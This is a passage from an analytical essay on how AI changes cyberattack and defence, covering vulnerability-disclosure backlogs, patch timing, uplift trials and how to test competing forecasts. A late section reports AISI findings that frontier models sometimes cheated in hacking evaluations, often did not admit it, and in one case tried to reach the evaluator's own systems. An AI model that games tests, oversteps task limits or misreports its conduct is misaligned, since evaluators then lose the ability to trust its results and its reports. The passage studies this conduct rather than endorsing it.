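Mozilla was fixing its own product, but Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws before attackers do, also covers open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse this software, and volunteers often maintain it. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from a later version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

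| Open-source flaws found with Claude | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three, and the backlog tripled. That was still better than in the spring, when the security company Tuskira counted about 25 reports and one and a half patches a day, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

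The true backlog is probably smaller than 4,458. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is much more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, including 15 new ones since September. That count is probably too low, since Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. But even by Anthropic's figures, only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

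Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity takes as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But successful defence would also keep that number low, because attackers rarely get to use a flaw that someone fixes before they learn of it. More worrying, roughly 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates. Garrity thinks this is because other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If he is right, attackers can find those flaws during the wait too.

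Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws with Anthropic's tool for scanning their own code in the three weeks after its release. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching.

### From discovery to installation

If a researcher privately reports a flaw in the cabinet maker's remote-access product, the vendor has to confirm it, write a patch and release it. Then the cabinet maker's contractor has to notice the patch, check that it won't break anything and install it. Tuskira estimates that large organisations take three to five months to get from the private report to the installed fix.

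| Stage | Help that AI gives defenders | Help that AI gives attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Large | Large |
| Confirming it | Large if the AI can test its own findings | Large, for the same reason |
| Writing the patch | Some, but people still review it | None |
| After the patch is public | Little so far with testing and installation | Large, because the patch shows where the flaw was |

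Software makers normally keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, but Anil Madhavapeddy argues in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits before then. Once the patch is out, attackers have much more information to work from. In 2025 a researcher, either Murphy or Stone, used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions and the record of code changes to exploit several serious flaws within hours. That model is now old, and a criminal has since used exploit_agent to automate the same kind of work.

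The defenders' steps are slower. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. According to Tuskira, organisations then commonly spend two to six weeks testing a patch for ordinary software, and longer for specialised equipment.

Figures for how soon attackers exploit a flaw seem to conflict. Mandiant found that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2024 they began an average of one day before the patch, and in 2025 seven days before. But Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% of the exploited flaws were exploited on or before the day of publication.

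The two figures can both be right. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months can pull an average below zero but barely change a median. So the typical exploited flaw still leaves time to install a patch, though a large minority leave none. Neither figure shows how soon attackers could exploit a flaw if they tried.

Organisations are taking longer to patch flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to patch in Verizon's data rose from 32 days to 43. That figure probably leaves out the many flaws that organisations never fully fixed. The data end in October 2025, so the slowdown began before AI tools started finding flaws in large numbers. A US government directive now calls for some patches within three days.

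That flood has made quick patching harder. Microsoft fixed 1,235 flaws in its November 2026 release, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026).

Rushing a patch is also risky, because a patch that nobody has fully tested can break the system it protects. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US air traffic authority and the National Security Agency (NSA), and many experts blamed rushed patching. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to a patch, but Microsoft and the Transportation Department gave other explanations. A Cloud Security Alliance analysis found no public proof that patches for AI-found flaws had caused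 all the failures, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone think the usual debate about attack and defence describes companies like Google, which have large security teams and can adopt new tools quickly. They call most organisations "trailing-edge", meaning that they run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

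Like Zhuo and colleagues, Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled attackers has protected many of these organisations, so neglecting security could look like a sensible way to save money. They expect AI to remove this protection, partly by making culprits harder to identify. Faster exploits would also give a slow organisation less time to install a patch, so it would have to become quicker than today's best defenders.

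Under the earlier formula, better tools for everyone can make such a firm worse off. When both sides find 10% of the 100 flaws, a firm that installs no patches is exposed to the 10 that attackers found and the 10 that patches reveal, or 19 after allowing for overlap. When both sides find 90%, it is exposed to 99. A firm that installs every patch is exposed to 9 in both cases.

Attackers won't use all 99. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws published in 2026 by mid-November were known to have been exploited. Garrity found that the number exploited within a month of publication held steady at about 200 in the first half of the year, although many more flaws were being published. This finding is the best evidence against Murphy and Stone's forecast, but it covers only the months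 before ARTEX appeared, and evidence of exploitation often comes late.

Murphy and Stone accept that AI helps defenders too. It can review code, track which machines run which software, and flag suspicious traffic. An automatic inventory might have prevented the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, which had patched most of its systems but overlooked one old application. Attackers used that application to steal records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended such an inventory, but Equifax hadn't acted on it.

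The two researchers doubt that these tools will reach slow organisations in time. Each company has to fit them to its own systems, which takes money and staff. Many will pay for this only after an attack, and if many companies are attacked at once, there may not be enough specialists to hire. Customers also bear part of the harm, so a company can save money on security at their expense.

But Murphy and Stone may underrate how much protection a small firm can get from its suppliers. If the cabinet maker's software updates itself, or a large provider runs its email and files, the firm benefits from the supplier's AI without doing anything. Neither would help with a leaked password, which many of the autumn's attacks relied on. Changing a password takes minutes and needs no patch, though, so a firm that looks for its own leaks can fix one much faster than a software flaw.

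### What mistakes cost each side

Suppose a model produces 100 reports of flaws in a program, and half are wrong. An attacker can have software try all 100 on a private copy of the program and throw away the failures. A volunteer maintainer who spends an hour on each report loses 50 hours to the false ones, and can't safely ignore any report because it might be real.

Daniel Stenberg had a worse experience with curl. Anthropic sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 in a published tally, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) and VulnCheck. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced flaw-reporting programmes, including curl's, to close.

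These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 94.2%, partly because that figure covers only findings that outside firms had checked, and most of the reports sent to maintainers had skipped that check. The figure also counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Claude also overstates how dangerous its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

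A defender can avoid much of this work by making the model prove its claims. Mozilla found earlier models impractical because of their false alarms, but the problem eased once a model had to produce a test that triggered the bug. AISI found that asking a model only to read the source code was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through exaggerated findings. The methods in which the model attacked the running system gave clearer results.

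Testing can't fully remove the defenders' disadvantage. A faulty patch can take down a bank's payments, while a faulty exploit usually wastes only a little of an attacker's computing time. Attackers' failures can also add to the defenders' work, as the PHP episode showed. But defenders have an advantage when they test a copy of their own network, because an intruder who makes the same mistakes on the real network may get caught.

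### Schneier's five unknowns

Bruce Schneier described how defenders might eventually win in an April 2026 essay, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. By "instant software" he means programs that AI writes on demand for one person or organisation, who may delete them after use. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study, and a flaw in one such program doesn't expose millions of other users. He imagines networks in which AI agents constantly look for flaws and repair them. Whether this happens depends on five things that he says nobody knows:

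1. How well AI will find flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret. He expects it to succeed soon.
2. How much better AI will get at writing secure code. In April he thought its code was generally full of flaws.
3. How quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them.
4. How many flaws there are, how hard the subtle ones are to find, and how well attackers coordinate.
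5. Whether attackers can corrupt the defenders' own AI, for instance by hiding instructions in text that it reads.

The third has the most evidence, which so far favours attackers except at the best-staffed companies. Mozilla's results bear on the fourth, because it has not run out of bugs to find even in a heavily tested browser, which contained more flaws than years of human effort had uncovered. The fifth could undo the defenders' progress on the other four, because an AI that repairs a network needs the power to change everything on it.

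Schneier expects old software to remain a weak point even if new software becomes very secure. Many internet-connected cameras, appliances and industrial machines have no team to update them, and some can't accept a patch.

### Who comes out ahead, and when

By spring 2026, companies were probably already gaining more than attackers if they wrote their own software, employed enough engineers to fix it and could update their customers automatically. Firefox is the clearest case. Customers of these companies also benefit if they leave automatic updates on.

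Volunteer maintainers are behind for now because they receive reports of flaws about seven times as fast as they produce patches. They could catch up if AI becomes able to write patches they can trust, or if old flaws start to run out, but nobody knows how many are left.

Organisations that install patches by hand will probably fall further behind through 2027. The NCSC expects freely available models comparable to GPT-6 Astra to appear that year, and replacing old systems often takes longer. A hospital with a scanner that can't accept patches stays exposed until it replaces the machine or cuts it off from the network. The cabinet maker could improve its security within a week if its contractor turned on automatic updates and changed the saved password.

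## What evidence would tell the two positions apart

Both sides often cite the same facts. The US consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 AI models and found that only one could carry out a full attack chain. A supporter of the limits view can point to the 17 that failed. Booz Allen took the result as a warning, because a model that can do even part of an intrusion on its own reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs. The result fits both views because neither implies how many of the models should have succeeded.

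Much of the public record has the same problem, including the NCSC's finding that AI agents exploited old weaknesses.

### How far an observation should change a belief

An observation helps to decide between two views only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If *A* and *B* are the only two possibilities:

probability of *A* afterwards = P(*A*) × P(observation if *A*) / [P(*A*) × P(observation if *A*) + P(*B*) × P(observation if *B*)]

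In an invented example, the cabinet maker's owner thinks the two views are equally likely. She then reads about a company that lost data to an AI-assisted attack. She estimates that the probability of seeing such a story this month was 0.6 if partial automation is enough and 0.4 if AI's limits keep the danger small. Her confidence in the partial-automation view should rise from 50% to 60%.

Suppose she learns instead that small firms' losses have doubled in a year, which she considers 80% likely if the partial-automation view is true and 10% likely if the limits view is true. Her belief in the partial-automation view should then rise to 89%. If she finds that losses have not doubled, it should fall to 18%.

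Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. It is 1.5 for the news story and 8 for the losses, so about five such stories, if independent, would be as informative as the one figure on losses. But many of the autumn's reports were about a single tool, ARTEX, so treating each report as new evidence would make someone too confident.

The calculation also works only if the two views are incompatible, and in their general form both can be true. A fair way to test them could be to restate them as predictions about the next two years. The partial-automation prediction would be that AI substantially increases the harm from cyberattacks, even if no model can reliably break into well-defended systems. The limits prediction would be that attackers use more AI but harm stays close to its earlier trend. Each side should write down its probabilities before the results come in, because it is easy to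 believe afterwards that one expected them.

### Five things to measure

The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides AI's effect on risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm each successful attack causes. Multiplying the four gives the expected loss.

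Suppose AI leads to ten times as many attacks, but attacks succeed half as often because the AI is clumsy, and the average loss per successful attack falls to a fifth because the new victims are small. There would be five times as many victims, but the total loss would be unchanged (10 × ½ × ⅕ = 1).

Losses are harder to count than attacks. According to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC cites a government research estimate that attacks cost UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. One estimate can't establish a trend, and a few large attacks can distort a year's total. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025.

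| What to measure | Prediction if partial automation is enough | Prediction if AI's limits keep the danger small | What is known now | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of intrusions that begin with an exploit | It rises as exploits get cheaper | It stays about the same | 32% in Mandiant's 2025 cases | AI that finds leaked passwords adds to the risk but lowers this share |
| Time from patch to first attack | It falls, and more firms become victims | It may fall, but the number of victims hardly changes | VulnCheck's median from a flaw's publication to the first sign of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026 | The first attack may hit only one victim |
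| Attacks on little-used software and small organisations | They grow faster than attacks on popular software and large companies | The mix of victims hardly changes | A few cases, such as the schools in Africa and Latin America | Small firms keep few records and may report nothing |
| Losses as well as attempts | Both rise substantially | Attempts rise much faster than losses | £14.7 billion a year in the UK | One very costly attack can dominate a year |
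| Skill of the people caught | More beginners commit attacks that used to need an expert | Experienced criminals still commit most serious attacks | One capable person directed the AI in the Mexican breach | Beginners are probably easier to catch |

A fair test of the time from patch to attack has to use one measure throughout. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. That statement is hard to compare with VulnCheck's median.

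The skill of the people caught has also become harder to judge. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) looked at six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's online security contests. In 2026, contestants took a median of five minutes to solve their first hard challenge. The researchers concluded that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. So using a sophisticated exploit no longer proves that a suspect is an expert. Investigators would have to look at what the suspect could do before using AI, or at the suspect's conversations with the AI.

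Small organisations' losses are probably the best single measure. If automating part of an attack is enough, these losses should rise faster than large companies' losses, because AI would make it worthwhile to attack targets that experts used to ignore. A general crime wave or a change in the economy would be less likely to produce that pattern.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

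A randomised trial can estimate uplift, meaning how much AI improves an attacker's performance, by giving AI to a random half of the participants and comparing their results with the other half's. Records of real attacks can't measure uplift because they don't show how the same attacker would have done without AI.

AISI commissioned such a trial from the research institute RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people, from novices to people with technical training, attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

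Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI helped mainly at the beginning, by giving novices the basic knowledge or motivation to continue.

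The trial was too small to show whether AI made a difference. Suppose there were 39 novices in each group, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the observed difference. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect.

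The AI models' safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. A criminal using an open-weight model with no safeguards would have lost less time.

The trial was out of date within a month of publication. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the same challenges that people in the trial had been given eight hours and a chatbot to solve. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a program froze.

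The second study had no novices and no control group, so its claim that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do this is an inference. The inference is reasonable, though, because the researchers typed nothing a novice couldn't have typed.

A contest at an American university suggests why the agents did so much better than people with chatbots. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 contestants who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. The contestants' vague instructions often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32.

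Some contestants who knew little about security but a lot about AI got competitive scores. A trial that gives beginners a chatbot therefore partly measures how well they use chatbots.

Findings from other studies differ on whether novices or experts gain more. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each person worked on two programs, using AI on one chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing, and details the AI made up sometimes misled them when they looked for vulnerabilities. Reverse engineering is only one part of exploit writing, and all the participants had some experience of using AI for such work.

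The training company Hack The Box found the reverse in a three-day contest. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) compares the 120 teams that used AI agents with the 958 human-only teams. According to Hack The Box, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those that used it may have been better organised to begin with. The randomised studies by RAND and by Basque and colleagues are better evidence on who gains more, and both suggest that novices do.

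A more useful trial would randomly assign novices and experts to use no AI, a chatbot or an agent, with safeguards off in some groups. It would also cover the work before and after the break-in. Once an agent can solve a technical challenge alone, an expert and a novice who use it get the same result, so any remaining difference must come from choosing targets, staying hidden and making money.

### Cyber ranges with defenders who respond

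RAND's challenges, like Zero Energy, had nobody responding to alarms. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders, although such tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

A test could randomly assign AI to attackers and, separately, to defenders. If attackers with AI did better against a typical security team even when the team also had AI, that would support the partial-automation view. If their advantage disappeared whenever defenders responded, that would support the limits view, at least for organisations that have a security team. To separate the effects of detection and hardening, the test should let some defenders only respond to alarms and others only strengthen the machines.

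A test that gave AI only to attackers would be biased, because AI can also help defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested 58 people on defensive tasks. With AI's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions.

The main obstacle is the number of skilled people such a test needs. In early 2025 IARPA (2025), the research agency of the US intelligence services, had 20 professional testers attack a simulated company network for two eight-hour days each, a total of 320 hours of expert work. Dividing the same 20 people among the four combinations of attackers and defenders would leave five in each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers can replace human attackers with cheaper AI agents, but then the test measures what AI can do alone, not how much it helps a person.

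### Models that cheat on the tests

A test score is good evidence only if the model earned it in the intended way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI counts as cheating any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules and that the model takes as a shortcut to the goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

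| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are minimums because the AI monitor AISI used may have missed some attempts. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

Many attempts to cheat fail, and AISI's staff read the records of every evaluation it publishes to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result, so the rates don't mean that published scores are about a tenth too high. AISI knows of no published score that a model got by cheating, but it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. The models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

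An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these a reliable measurement.

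Counting every cheat as a failure can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a model seems to solve 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 12 of them, its score without cheating would be between 48 and 60, because it might have solved some of the 12 properly.

When a model cheats on a hacking test, the method matters to this dispute. Looking up the solution online doesn't show that the model can attack a system with no published solution, but breaking into the computer running the test does show real hacking ability, since criminals wouldn't follow the test's rules. When a configuration mistake made one AISI test impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. The run counts as a failed test, but AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems, so it is still evidence about what the model might do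 in an attack.

### What investigators can't see

It is hard to tell whether the attacker in a real attack used AI at all. Investigators usually examine the victim's machines after the break-in, where they can see which accounts the intruder used and which files were copied. They rarely see the attacker's own computer, where any instructions to an AI and its replies would be.

Published cases are therefore very weak evidence of how common AI attacks are. Suppose there are 1,000 intrusions in a month, and five are publicly reported as AI attacks. Investigators may have recognised and reported half of ten AI attacks, or one in a hundred of 500, so AI could have carried out 1% of the intrusions or half of them. If the number of reports rises to 20 the next month, that may be only because investigators have learned what to look for.

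Proof that an attacker used AI also doesn't show that the AI made a difference. A group that used an agent to find a leaked password might have found it with an ordinary search tool. AI can also make the traces of an attack harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target. If this happened in a real break-in, investigators could easily mistake two intruders for one.

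An AI company can see that somebody asked its model for help with an attack, but often not whether the attack worked, while investigators see the damage but not the requests. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links the requests to the damage. It would help with attackers who use commercial services, but would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

A random sample of intrusions would be more informative than a collection of striking cases, because it would include the ordinary attacks that never make the news. Investigators could sample, say, 200 intrusions, look equally hard for signs of AI in each, and publish how many had such signs, how many had none and how many they could not judge. They would still miss well-hidden AI, but repeating the study each year with the same methods would show whether the share of intrusions with signs of AI was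 growing.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The table lists NCSC predictions that can be checked, as reported by Constantin, The Straits Times and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC uses the British government's definitions, in which "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | Would it separate the two views? |
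|---|---|---|
| By 2028, a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware | Highly likely | Hardly; one attack fits both |
| By 2028, China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their political goals | Highly likely | Hardly; frequent use may still add little harm |
| By 2028, attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely | Yes, if somebody counts the victims and the losses |
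| An unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months" (November 2026) | A "real prospect" | Yes, if serious incidents rise too |

The ransomware forecast attracted the most attention but is among the least useful for settling the dispute. Attackers already target infrastructure. According to Constantin, the UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. "AI-powered malware" could also mean either a program that queries a model while it runs or one that a model helped to write. A stricter forecast would specify which, and how much disruption counts.

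The forecast of an unprecedented rise is more useful because the limits view gives no reason to expect such a rise in serious incidents. But Richard Horne's phrase, as quoted in The Straits Times, was "real prospect", which is not one of the terms with a fixed probability, so if no rise comes, he can fairly say he never called it likely.

The NCSC's counts could test the two positions. It counted 1,831 reports and 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. If reports double in the following year but nationally significant incidents don't, that would favour the limits view. If both double, that would favour the partial-automation view, although attackers might have become more active for other reasons, such as a war.

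The comparison works only if the NCSC keeps counting incidents the same way. Its previous review listed 204 nationally significant incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, and in April 2026 Horne described the number as "fairly steady". A fall from 204 to 80 is hard to reconcile with that, so the NCSC may have changed its definition between the two reviews. Taken at face value, the fall would mean that serious attacks dropped by 60% in the year when AI's hacking ability grew fastest.
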